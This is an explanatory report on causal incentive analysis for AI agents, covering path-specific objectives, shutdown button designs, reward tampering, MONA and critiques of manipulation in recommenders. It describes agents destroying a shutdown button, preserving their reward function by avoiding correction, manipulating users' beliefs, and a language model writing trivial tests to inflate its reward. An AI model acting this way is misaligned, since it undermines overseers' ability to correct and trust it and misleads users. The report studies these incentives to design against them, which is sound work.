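Computing an incentive requires all the model's functions and probabilities, but the graph alone can rule one out. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision to a utility node through X. In the recommender's diagram, such a path leads from posts through influenced opinions to clicks. If the utility is predicted clicks instead, no arrow leads from influenced opinions to utility, which removes the path and rules out the incentive to control those opinions.

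The criterion is sound, meaning that if there is no such path, no model with that graph contains the incentive. Without such a path, either no path leads from the decision to X, so X is the same whatever the agent chooses, or no path leads from X to utility, so changing X doesn't change utility. In both cases U(X_d) equals U under all background conditions, so the two expectations can't differ.

The criterion is also complete, meaning that if the path exists, at least one model with that graph contains the incentive. Carey and colleagues construct a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and every other variable is 0, so utility equals the decision. The agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it would have had under a choice of 0, the agent would get a utility of 0.

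Completeness guarantees only that one such model exists, and it may not be the real one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* states that a diagram can rule out instrumental goals but never establish that they are present. If clicking one panda post raises the chance of clicking each later one only to 0.6, pandas yield about 0.92 clicks, fewer than cats. The agent then shows cats and has no incentive to control the user's opinions, even though the graph is the same as before.

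*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formalises a related idea, an agent's intention to cause an outcome, and proves that the same graphical criteria apply to it.

### Still an expectation

An instrumental control incentive is itself a difference between two averages, so it can be zero even when the agent has a large influence. In the earlier lamp example, an agent can wire a lamp to match a coin toss or to reverse it. If the agent's utility is the lamp's brightness, both wirings have an expected utility of 1/2, and substituting the brightness from one into the other leaves the average at 1/2. The agent has no incentive to control the lamp, even though on every toss its choice decides whether the lamp is lit.

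Now suppose the agent gets 1 whenever the lamp and coin disagree. It reverses the wiring and expects 1. If the coin stayed the same but the lamp were in the state it would have had under the matching arrangement, the agent would get 0, so the incentive is as large as it can be.

The definition still takes an expectation, but it improves on the earlier constraints by averaging utility under an intervention that changes the lamp and leaves the coin and everything else as they were. This preserves the pairing between lamp and coin, which a plain average of brightness loses. A missing path gives a stronger guarantee, because the intervention then leaves utility unchanged on each occasion, without relying on gains and losses to cancel.

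### Value of control and response incentives

An agent may benefit from controlling something it can't affect. A chess player would benefit if the opponent resigned immediately, but usually can't make that happen. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) counted such cases as "intervention incentives". Carey and colleagues object that this overstates what shapes an agent's policy. *Agent Incentives* uses an older term, "value of control", for variables the agent would gain from setting if it could. It also defines a "response incentive", which exists when every optimal policy would respond to some change in the variable.

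Everitt, Fox and colleagues illustrate the differences with Mr Jones, who reads the weather forecast and decides whether to turn on his lawn sprinkler. He also sees whether his newspaper has arrived.

| Variable | Value of control | Response incentive | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Yes | Yes | No |
| Forecast | Yes, to make it more accurate | Yes | No |
| Newspaper's arrival | No | No | No |
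| Greenness of the grass | Yes | No | Yes |

For an off switch, designers want a response incentive without an instrumental control incentive. The agent should react when somebody presses the switch, but gain nothing by influencing whether they press it.

### The earlier proposals in one notation

Armstrong and colleagues draw reward learning as a causal graph. In the general case, the agent's policy affects the history, and the history affects which reward function it learns. Unbiased updates leave this path in place, because unriggability only requires that certain averages along it stay the same. The chess agent shows how little this requirement can achieve. Its policy, treated as one decision, is to swap its reward functions and deliberately lose, which gives it an expected reward of 1. If it still lost every game but had the reward function it would have had without the swap, it would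 get 0, so its entire reward depends on its control over which reward function it gets.

In the graph of an uninfluenceable process, the reward function depends only on the environment, so no path leads from the policy to the reward function. The agent may still want to influence what people tell it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* states that if every path from a variable to utility passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. Under some assumptions, this rule applies to the user's feedback, both for an agent that learns her goal directly and for one that works out what she would have said under a default policy.

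Utility indifference is harder to draw because the path from the agent's actions through the shutdown instruction to its utility remains, and the compensatory reward is supposed to cancel the effect numerically. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), Holtman notes that the diagram of the agent with his indifference safety layer fits the ordinary agent equally well.

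Utility indifference doesn't remove the instrumental control incentive on the instruction if the agent can manage the news, contrary to what Carey and Everitt say. In the earlier example, the agent paid 1 to make presses coincide exactly with bad conditions, and expected 9. Suppose it still paid, but the button was pressed at random half the time, as it would have been if the agent had left it alone. The agent would get 9 after a press and an average of 4 without one, or 6.5 overall (if shutting down is worth the same in all conditions). Because controlling the button raises its expected payoff from 6.5 to 9, the agent has an incentive to do so, even though the payoffs balance exactly.

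Causal indifference fixes this by making the agent's objective independent of whether anybody really presses the button. This removes the path from the agent's actions through the instruction to its objective, but the arrow from its actions to the instruction remains.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* uses the removal of paths as a design method. The designer draws one diagram of the real world and another of the imagined world in which the agent plans, then deletes or reroutes every arrow in the second diagram that lies on an unwanted path. Holtman applies this to an agent whose owners can type a better reward function into a terminal. The agent can either make ten paperclips for a reward of 10 or enter its own reward function, which gives 10^10000 in the next step whatever happens. An ordinary planner enters its own function. Holtman reroutes the arrows so that all future rewards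 in the imagined world depend on the function the terminal holds now. The agent then gets no extra reward for tampering, so it makes paperclips, and the terminal in the real world still works as before.

The same analysis applies to the bank-run forecaster. Its expected squared error is 0.02 when it announces 0.98. If it still announced 0.98 but depositors behaved as they would have after an announcement of 0.1, its error would be 0.86. The difference between these errors measures its incentive to control the depositors. The counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers that nobody reads, so a diagram with separate outcomes for hidden and published answers has no path from the answer through depositors to the score.

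| Proposal | Variable | Can the agent affect it? | Does a path run through it to utility? | Incentive to control it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased updates | Learned reward function | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Uninfluenceable learning | Learned reward function | No | No | None |
| Utility indifference | Shutdown instruction | Yes | Yes | Possible if the agent can manage the news |
| Causal indifference | Shutdown instruction | Yes | No | None |
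| Squared-error scoring | Forecast event | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Counterfactual oracle | Forecast event | Yes, once people read the answer | No | None |

### Finding a path that designers overlooked

Drawing the diagram can also reveal an incentive in a design that looks safe. One way to stop an agent from tampering with its reward function is to have it judge its plans by its current reward function, an idea that *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber. This design looks safe because the agent seems to have no reason to care about its future reward functions.

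The diagram still has a path from the agent's present action, through its future reward function and future actions, to how well the world scores by its present reward function. An agent that takes this path into account has reason to preserve its reward function. In the paper's grid of rocks and diamonds, such an agent avoids the user who would correct its reward function, and gathers rocks.

A second version plans as if its current reward function will direct all its later actions. This removes the path, so the agent neither avoids the user nor tampers with its reward function, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

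These results depend on certain arrows being absent, and the paper notes that the corresponding assumptions would be easy to miss without careful causal modelling. One assumption is that the reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the world. If other people or systems can inspect the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

### Is the analysis only as good as the graph?

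*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this type of incentive analysis descriptive, since it takes a causal graph as given and derives what the agent has an incentive to do. If the graph omits a real causal link, the analysis may miss an incentive. Everitt and colleagues accept that designers must know the causal relationships, but argue that this is less of a problem than it seems because those relationships often follow directly from design choices about the agent and its objective.

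Engineers who build a recommender know whether its reward comes from real clicks or from a model's predictions. They don't need a complete theory of the user's mind to apply the criterion, because unnecessary arrows can only make it more cautious. They can draw every arrow they are unsure about, then look for a place where they are certain no path gets through. The best place is usually the objective, because they wrote it themselves.

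But even there, the training data can introduce an arrow from influenced opinions to predicted clicks that is missing from the designers' diagram. Everitt and colleagues warn that the click predictor must not include the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. Suppose developers train it on complete five-post sequences, in which the average user sees 2.6 panda suggestions and clicks 2.0 of them. The predictor learns that people click pandas 77 percent of the time. It then predicts about 2.4 clicks for five panda posts, and the agent shows pandas.

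Records of what the system and its users do may not reveal the mistake. Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams that give identical probabilities under every policy, although only one has an arrow from X to utility. This can happen if X always copies the agent's decision, because the data then fit equally well whether utility depends on X or on the decision itself. Only an intervention on X would distinguish the two diagrams. The chess game has a similar problem, because the prior with impossible worlds gives a graph with no path from the policy to the learned reward function, yet the agent behaves just as before.

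This dependence on causal assumptions is hard to avoid by switching to another method. Carey and colleagues cite an argument that nobody can infer incentives without such assumptions. A designer who doesn't draw a graph still makes these assumptions but leaves them unstated, so nobody can check them.

Other limits remain even when the graph is right. The criterion gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it can't compare the strengths of two incentives, and causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in a diagram. The results above also assume a single decision by a single agent. Everitt and colleagues give a counterexample for systems with several parts. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses actions to earn good scores from the critic, which learns to predict the reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's score, and no path from the actor's action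 to that score passes through the state of the world. The actor nevertheless behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic has learned which actions lead to states with high reward.

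## How do path-specific objectives remove the motive to manipulate?

A path-specific objective lets designers choose which causal paths count towards an agent's score, even when they can't stop its actions from affecting people. A recommender, for example, has to show its users something, and what they see will change them a little.

Researchers already use path-specific effects in medicine and in the study of discrimination. Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, describe a system that screens CVs. An applicant's gender may influence the system's prediction directly, which is unfair, or through the applicant's degree, which they label fair. To isolate the unfair path, an auditor changes the gender in a causal model but keeps the degree at its actual value, then checks whether the prediction changes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific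 Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply the same operation to an agent's reward.

### Delicate and robust state

The method divides the environment at each time step into a robust state S and a delicate state Z. A part of the environment is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage through deliberate action. A user's political beliefs are an example. The bandwidth that a recommender's videos consume is robust, because the designers know what it costs and can subtract that cost from the agent's reward.

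A reward can be hard to write for several reasons. There may be no ethical ranking of the possible values, as with political views, or designers may not trust themselves to write the ranking down. They may also be unable to enforce it. For example, if Z is the memory that stores the reward function, an altered function may not penalize the agent for the alteration. The law may forbid a reward, since deliberately moving an asset's market price can count as manipulation. Designers may also want a division of labour, as when a judge applies the law as it stands and ignores the political consequences.

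Leaving the delicate state Z out of the reward function doesn't remove the motive to manipulate it. The recommender in the earlier example earned reward only for clicks and still had a reason to change its user's opinions. Path-specific objectives remove that reason, but they make the agent safe only if Z is also stable, meaning that effects the agent has no motive to produce are unlikely to do harm.

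### Scoring an action

The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a default action ā.
2. Work out the values Z_ā that the delicate state would take from now on if the agent took the default action.
3. For each action a that the agent could take, work out the rewards that would follow if the agent took a but the delicate state still had the values Z_ā.
4. Take the action with the highest expected total.

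In symbols, the score of action a is

U_{π, Z_ā, a}(ε)

where ε stands for the background conditions and π is the policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. Strictly, the path-specific effect is this score minus the utility of the default action, but subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change their order.

In the earlier example of cat and panda posts, with cats as the default, cat posts score 0.97 clicks and panda posts score 0.66, so the agent shows cats.

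With pandas as the default, the calculation uses the opinions of a panda enthusiast. Cats still score 0.97, but pandas now score 2.0. The agent therefore shows pandas, which turns the user into an enthusiast, although the agent has no motive to change her. As with a counterfactual reward, the agent's behavior under a path-specific objective depends on the default the designers choose.

### Why the motive disappears

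Proposition 1 in the paper states that the modified graph admits no instrumental control incentive over the delicate state. Putting in Z_ā is equivalent to deleting the arrows into the delicate state from the agent's present and later actions and from the robust state. The arrows from the robust state must be deleted because an agent could otherwise influence the delicate state indirectly, for instance by changing which friends appear in a user's feed and letting them change her mind. No directed path then leads from the action to Z, so the graphical criterion rules out the incentive in every model with that graph.

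The value Z_ā is the same whichever action the agent considers, under every set of background conditions, so the result doesn't depend on gains and losses cancelling. Arrows out of the delicate state remain, so the agent can still tailor its posts to the user's opinions. The proposition describes the imagined world in which the agent scores its actions, but in the real world the arrows into her opinions remain too.

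Carey, Fox and Everitt contrast this with impact measures, which penalise an agent when a user's actual preferences differ from those she would have had under safe content. An agent with an impact measure tries to avoid change, while an agent with a path-specific objective doesn't try to cause it. If the user starts to change her mind for reasons of her own, the agent with the impact measure may have a reason to pull her back, because its penalty depends on her actual preferences, but the agent with the path-specific objective has no such reason.

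### Three ways to estimate the natural course

Designers rarely know exactly how the delicate state would develop under the default, so Farquhar and colleagues compare three ways to choose the value to use for it.

| Method | Value put in | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What the delicate state would become under a default policy | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | What a simple rule predicts from its present value | Knowledge of how it usually changes |
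| Fixed state | Its value at a recorded moment | A measurement, and little expected change |

Suppose a user clicks football articles with probability 0.6 and cooking articles with probability 0.5, and the football season ends this week. Her probability of clicking football articles will then drop to 0.3 whatever she sees. A recommender that must choose next week's articles today will pick football if it uses a fixed state, and will get half the clicks it predicts. It will pick cooking if it uses a state baseline with a rule about the end of the season. A policy baseline can also capture changes that depend on the default, such as her interest reviving if the default feed includes summer tournaments.

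All three remove the incentive only if the value put in doesn't depend, even indirectly, on the agent's present action. The earlier click predictor trained on complete sequences of posts would break this condition. If the values put in are the ones the agent's own policy actually produces, the objective becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues first test the method on a small problem. An agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

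| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, then the episode ends | Reward 1, then the episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, then the episode ends |
| Barge | The person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path for a reward of 10. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Barging and then taking the short path therefore scores 0, and the agent takes the long path for 1. (If delay cost nothing, barging and then walking the long way would also score 1, so the agent needs at least a slight preference for finishing early.)

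Farquhar and colleagues also use an "oracle" return, which subtracts 11 for barging, to judge the results. They assume that the designers of a real system wouldn't know how to write this penalty.

| Agent | Ordinary return | Return with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random errors | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row has a 10 percent chance of acting at random at each step, so it occasionally knocks the person into the river by accident. Its two returns differ by about 0.53 and the penalty is 11, so this probably happens in roughly one episode in twenty. After an accident, the agent takes the person's new position as given and uses the short path, for an oracle return of 10 − 11 = −1. If it took the long path instead, it would get 1 − 11 = −10.

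The agent can adapt in this way because it updates the fixed state before each decision. But updating also makes any damage it has done part of the next starting point, so it has no reason to help the person out of the river.

### A simulated recommender

The second experiment uses a simulation from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks predict which article each user will click. A user who clicks becomes more loyal and visits more often, and every user becomes slightly more interested in the kind of article they just saw. Farquhar and colleagues treat preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they consider it fine for a platform to build loyalty by giving good service.

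The networks learn from clicks by gradient descent, and every ten steps copies of the best networks replace the worst. This selection creates the incentive to manipulate, because it favours networks whose users have become loyal and predictable. The path-specific versions change the score used for selection. With a fixed state, the score uses the preferences that users had at the start. With a policy baseline, it uses the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. With a state baseline, it uses preferences that shift slightly at each step towards each user's favourite type of article.

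Farquhar and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. All three versions slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with no intervention, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer.

Preferences still drifted. Users in this simulation always become more interested in what they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them what they already like. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues also had no oracle return to compare with, because they didn't know what good behaviour towards users' preferences would be.

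The experiment is good evidence that selection can create a motive to change users and that a path-specific score can weaken its effects. It is weaker evidence about real platforms, because the researchers wrote the rules by which preferences changed and so could calculate a baseline that a real platform would have to estimate.

### Taylor's ignored channel

Several earlier proposals use the same calculation with different values. For example, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), Taylor tries to make an agent maximise something while "ignoring the effect through" a chosen channel. Taylor credits the original idea to Chris Olah.

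Let A be the agent's action, B the channel and C the outcome. Taylor's agent draws one action from a distribution d and works out what it does to B. It then draws a second action from a distribution d′ and works out the outcome C as if B had the value that the first draw gave it:

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B))

A distribution d is optimal if no distribution d′ scores better than d when both are evaluated against d. The agent's own usual behavior therefore sets the value of the channel, whereas Farquhar and colleagues have the designer choose a default.

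Taylor's example is a shutdown game with four possible actions. The utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and otherwise rewards shutting down.

| Action | Is the button pressed? | Utility with no press | Utility with a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

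An ordinary agent destroys the button and gets 9. Taylor's agent can't settle on a single action. If it always shut down, nobody would press the button, and it would then do better to make paperclips. If it always made paperclips, somebody would press the button, and it would then do better to shut down. The only solution is to choose between shutting down and making paperclips with equal probability, which gives a calculated utility of 5.

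This agent leaves the button alone, as intended. But its real utility is always 0, because somebody presses the button whenever it makes paperclips and nobody does when it shuts down. The calculation treats the press as unrelated to the action, even though the action determines it.

If the designer sets a default, there is no need to randomise. When the default is to shut down, the calculation assumes that the button isn't pressed, so the agent makes 10 paperclips, gets shut down and never touches the button. When the default is to make paperclips, the calculation assumes that the button is pressed, so the agent shuts down at once, although nobody would have asked it to.

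A commenter on Taylor's post found another problem. Suppose somebody presses the button if and only if a fair coin lands heads, and the agent sees the coin before acting. The agent earns 2 for making a paperclip if the button is pressed, and 1 for making a staple if it isn't. It should make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, for an average of 1.5. Under a version of Taylor's rule that applies to whole policies, the imagined press is independent of the coin the agent saw, so the agent always makes paperclips and averages 1.

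The path-specific formula avoids this mistake because it keeps the background conditions ε the same. An agent that has seen heads knows somebody would have pressed the button under the default too, so it makes a paperclip. It can respond to signs of a coming shutdown without having a motive to cause or prevent one.

### Other proposals in the same form

Current-reward-function optimisation also fits. This is the design, mentioned earlier, in which an agent judges its plans by its present reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* writes the change as a replacement of one sum by another. With S_t for the state of the world at time t, Θ_t for the reward function at that time and k for the present, the agent stops maximising

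Σ_{t>k} R(S_t; Θ_t)

and maximises

Σ_{t>k} R(S_t; Θ_k)

In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the reward function is the delicate state, and the designer fixes it at its present value. The second sum alone leaves the path through the agent's future actions intact. A path-specific objective cuts that path too, which gives the version of the design that lets people correct the agent.

Under that version, an agent can waste effort. It might push rocks into the goal area for several steps, receive a correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. An agent that learns its goal through an uninfluenceable process can expect a correction and prepare for several possible goals, which may make it more careful about side effects in the meantime.

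The other proposals differ in what they treat as delicate and what they put in:

| Proposal | Delicate state | Value put in |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor's ignored channel | The channel | The result of a separate draw from the agent's own actions |
| Decoupled approval | The mechanism that produces rewards | The result of a separate draw from the agent's policy |
| Counterfactual reward | The reward function | What it would have been under a default policy |
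| Current-reward-function optimisation | The reward function | What it is now |
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | What they were when developers trained the model |
| Context swapping | Users' preferences | Those of a different group of users |

In decoupled approval, people give feedback on an action other than the one the agent took, so the agent can't get a better grade for an action by using it to tamper with the grading. Context swapping moves each recommender to a different set of users at every step. This weakens the incentive to manipulate users but doesn't remove it, because the same sets are eventually reused.

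Uninfluenceable learning belongs in the same group as counterfactual rewards when a default policy defines what the agent learns. All the proposals compared here stop the agent from trying to influence some part of the world, and each is safe only if that part can withstand the agent's unintended effects on it.

### Why experiments can't supply the score

A designer generally can't estimate path-specific scores by trying each action many times when actions have effects over more than one time step. Farquhar and colleagues explain this limit, citing a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005).

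Problems arise when the action affects a variable that influences reward along both a path the designer counts and one the designer excludes. Suppose a recommender's post today affects whether a user next visits in the morning or the evening. She sees news in the morning and films in the evening, and comes to like whichever she sees. Later, she clicks if the site's content at her usual hour matches her taste. Her visiting time is robust and her taste is delicate.

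To score today's post, the designer has to combine her visiting time after that post with the taste she would have developed after the default post. Suppose experiments show that she is equally likely to come in the morning or the evening after either post. Three accounts fit:

| How the post affects her visiting time | Do time and taste match in the calculation? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No effect: she comes at the same time after either post | Always | 1 |
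| Reversal: she comes at the opposite time after the other post | Never | 0 |
| The times after the two posts are unrelated | Half the time | 1/2 |

These cases correspond to the matching, reversed and separate lamps from the start of the report. No experiment can distinguish them, because nobody can show her both posts on the same occasion and watch what she does after each. The problem doesn't arise over a single time step, because her visiting time can't yet have affected her taste.

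In a simulation, designers can rerun the same occasion under the same background conditions, so they can compute the score exactly. For real people, they have to assume how the two outcomes are related or draw the delicate state from a baseline. Drawing from a baseline gives 1/2 in this example, whichever account is true. The agent still has no motive to change her taste, because the draw doesn't depend on its action, but it may badly misjudge which post to show.

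### Drawing the graph and the line

A path-specific objective needs more detail than the graphical test for incentives. For that test, designers could draw every arrow they were unsure about and look for a missing path. For a path-specific objective, they must divide the world into variables, decide which are delicate and estimate how the variables affect one another. Farquhar and colleagues admit that it is often unclear how to divide a real setting into variables. Designers must also observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard for something like a belief.

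Calling something delicate also has a drawback, because it removes the agent's motive to look after it. Carroll and colleagues group path-specific objectives with the objective that judges each moment by the preferences a person would have had without the agent. They show that an agent with the latter objective can choose clickbait, which gets more engagement at first but leaves users disillusioned.

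Suppose each clickbait post shown to a trusting reader is worth 10 to a site, and each news post is worth 8. After one clickbait post she loses her trust for good, and each later post is worth 1 if it is clickbait and 5 if it is news. The site will show her ten posts.

| How the agent treats her trust | What it shows | Actual total |
|---|---|---|
| As robust | News nine times, then clickbait | 82 |
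| As delicate, updated before each post | Clickbait once, then news | 55 |
| As delicate, fixed at its starting value | Clickbait every time | 19 |

An agent that treats the reader's trust as delicate calculates as if clickbait won't damage it. In the last row, it expects 100 and gets 19. The site and the reader would both do better if the agent had a reason to keep her trust, so it matters that Farquhar and colleagues classed loyalty as robust in their simulation. But the same reason could lead an agent to win trust it doesn't deserve. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision, and the designer has to make it because the mathematics doesn't determine the answer.

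### Cutting paths through the future

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a newer method from Google DeepMind, avoids drawing this line by removing the agent's interest in all later rewards (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). An ordinary agent chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards it expects to follow. A MONA agent counts only the immediate reward and an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. *MONA* uses a causal influence diagram to prove that such an agent has no control incentive over later states or rewards.

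Researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that had to write tests for a programming task and then write code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on better tests that it hadn't been trained on. With MONA, the measured reward was lower but the code was better.

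MONA doesn't need a list of delicate parts, but an agent trained this way can't learn a good long-term plan that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. The overseer also has to judge actions without seeing their outcomes, because if approval depends on outcomes, the agent can again gain by influencing its later evaluations.

Carroll and colleagues describe how this can happen by accident. A video site might choose each recommendation only to maximize predicted watch time for the current session. If the site keeps retraining its prediction model on the sessions its own recommendations produce, the system can approach the same policy as one that plans for the whole session, even though each choice looks short-sighted.

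A MONA agent also keeps its incentive to influence the overseer's immediate judgement. The method can't stop a chatbot from flattering a user in a single reply, because the reward for flattery comes immediately.

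## Can an agent with no motive to control something still change it systematically?

Path-specific objectives remove an agent's reason to influence a person, but not the influence itself. Anyone who uses them has to hope that the agent's accidental effects on her will be mild. In 2021, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman constructed a case where an agent with no motive to mislead anybody can still mislead every customer it deals with.

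### Two swords

A mobile game makes money by selling weapons. An algorithm picks each new player's first opponent and earns reward for whatever the player buys afterwards. One profitable strategy, which appears in a patent filing, is to match the new player with a much better player who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, thinks the weapon made the difference, and buys one.

Suppose the shop stocks a wooden spoon, a longsword for 5 and a flaming, sparkling sword for 20. The two swords are equally good, and new players know this. A player who loses to a longsword learns that swords are useful, still thinks the two are equally good, and buys the cheaper one. A player who loses to the flashy sword also learns that swords are useful, but she comes to overrate the flashy one and buys it.

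The designers don't want the algorithm to distort players' rankings of the weapons, so they score each opponent by what the player would buy if she still had her original rankings.

| Opponent's weapon | Skills after the match | Rankings after the match | Actual purchase | Purchase with original rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Original | 5 | 5 |
| Flashy sword | Sword | Favour the flashy sword | 20 | 5 |

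The flashy opponent's score drops from 20 to 5, so the algorithm neither gains nor loses by choosing him. Armstrong and Gorman remark that methods of this kind often still allow the bad choice.

### A sword and a mace

The flashy sword could instead be a flashy mace that, like the sword, costs 20 and is no better than the longsword. Players learn to fight by watching whoever beats them, and a mace requires different skills from a sword, so a match against the mace changes the player's skills as well as her rankings.

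To score this opponent, the algorithm has to predict what a player with mace skills and her original rankings would buy. The data contain no such player, because everyone who met the mace has both the new skills and the inflated ranking, and everyone who met the longsword has neither. A model in which purchases depend on rankings fits every record perfectly, and so does a model in which they depend on skills.

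| Opponent's weapon | Actual purchase | Score if purchases depend on rankings | Score if purchases depend on skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Mace | 20 | 5 | 20 |

If the algorithm adopts the second model, it matches everyone with the mace, just as it did before the designers changed its objective. It does the same if it gives the second model any probability p above zero, because the mace then scores 5 + 15p, which is more than 5.

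The two examples differ in the mutual information between skills and rankings. Suppose half of the players meet each opponent. With two swords, all players end up with the same skills, so skills provide 0 bits of information about rankings. The algorithm must predict what a player with sword skills and original rankings would buy, and its data include thousands of such players. With the mace, skills fully identify rankings, so they provide 1 bit. The algorithm can then use skills as a stand-in for rankings, which works for every player in its data and fails only in the imagined case that the designers care about.

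Collecting more data helps less than one might expect, because the data may come from unusual people. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 players have new skills and their original rankings after buying the mace. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys the mace because it looks good and never notices how powerful it is. If all 10 players are like this artist, the algorithm will predict a purchase of 20 for everybody and will choose opponents for all 10,000 players based on those 10.

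*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) cites a study that infers people's hidden opinions from gradual shifts in their behaviour over many interactions, with some added assumptions. In the game, this would require skills and rankings to change at different speeds, so that after some matches a player has one without the other.

### Which of the replies stand?

Everitt welcomed the critique and agreed that an agent with no control incentive over a variable may still influence it as a side effect, especially when the variable and the agent's utility are statistically dependent. He explained that he and his colleagues added "instrumental" to the concept's name because it was meant to capture an agent's instrumental goals. Holtman had a similar worry about wording and chose to write that such methods "suppress" an incentive rather than remove it.

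Armstrong thought the problem was more dangerous than that. He replied that when two variables share information, the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected one.

Who is right depends on why players buy the mace. If purchases depend on rankings, the algorithm's second model is false and the designers have failed to build the objective they intended. They could test this by showing some players, after a match with the mace, statistics proving that both weapons win equally often. If the statistics restore these players' original rankings, leave their skills unchanged and lead them to buy the longsword, then purchases depend on rankings.

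Suppose purchases really depend on skills, so that people buy the mace because they know how to use it. The algorithm's predictions are then correct, and it has no instrumental control incentive over rankings, because a player with her original rankings would still spend 20. It still gives every player a false belief about the mace. This is a side effect, but a much more common one than the term suggests. If 5 of 100 available opponents carry a mace, random matching would mislead 5 percent of players, while this algorithm misleads all of them.

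Everitt's distinction and the theorem that a missing path rules out the incentive therefore both hold. Armstrong's reply is also valid, because a player can't tell from the outcome whether the algorithm had an incentive to control her beliefs or her skills.

Carey gives a further reason not to rely on the absence of an incentive. Take a system that uses Q-learning, which estimates the reward that each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If designers draw it as an agent that maximises reward, its effect on the future state of the world lies on a path to utility. They could equally well draw it as an agent that maximises the estimate

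q(s, d) = E[R | s, d]

where s is the present state, d the action and R the reward. The estimate depends only on s and d, so the future state is no longer on the path, and the incentive disappears from the diagram. But the system is physically the same, and its effects on the world may be just as finely tuned to its reward. In the game, the estimates would be 5 and 20, and the system would choose the mace under either description.

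Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that the single-decision test be used only when no other mechanism adapts to the intervention. Here the estimates adapt, because the system learned them from what earlier players did.

Holtman replied by redrawing the diagram. He found it unclear whether the example was meant to show that maximising purchases is bad or that distorting rankings is bad. He also thought Armstrong and Gorman had left out two arrows. One runs from skills to rankings, to explain why the two are correlated. The other runs directly from the choice of opponent to purchases. For example, an opponent who wins and steals everything the player owns will make her buy replacements.

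In the redrawn diagram, designers can hold both skills and rankings at their original values. The algorithm then has to predict what a player with her old skills and old rankings would buy, which it can learn from people who visit the shop before their first match. The mace no longer has an advantage. But the direct arrow is still there, so the algorithm now does best by matching newcomers with thieves. Designers could also hold the player's possessions fixed, and so on, but each step leaves the algorithm less able to increase sales. Holtman concedes that choosing opponents with a random number generator would be simpler in practice.

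His repair works for the mace, and it shows that designers should look for variables that carry the same information as the one they want to protect. But it doesn't establish where they should stop. Designers may well want the algorithm to improve a newcomer's skills, and they lose that benefit when they hold skills fixed.

### Why stability is easier to disprove than to prove

Farquhar and colleagues connect Armstrong and Gorman's problem to stability, the requirement that effects an agent has no motive to produce are unlikely to do harm. They compare a state that is stable but easy to manipulate to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

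They also borrow a distinction from computer security between protection against accidents and protection against attackers. A site that makes people type "Delete my repo" before it deletes their work is protected only against accidents, while a secret password would protect against both. Path-specific objectives are meant for things that, like the first site, can withstand accidents but not attacks, because these objectives remove the agent's motive to attack but don't prevent it from causing changes by accident.

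One example is enough to show that a state is unstable. In the recommender simulation, users' preferences drifted even under random recommendations. Proving that a state is stable is much harder. If deliberate action can easily damage a state, then some sequence of actions will damage it, and an agent may take those actions for an unrelated reason. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that any evidence for stability will be empirical, and that stability is a matter of degree.

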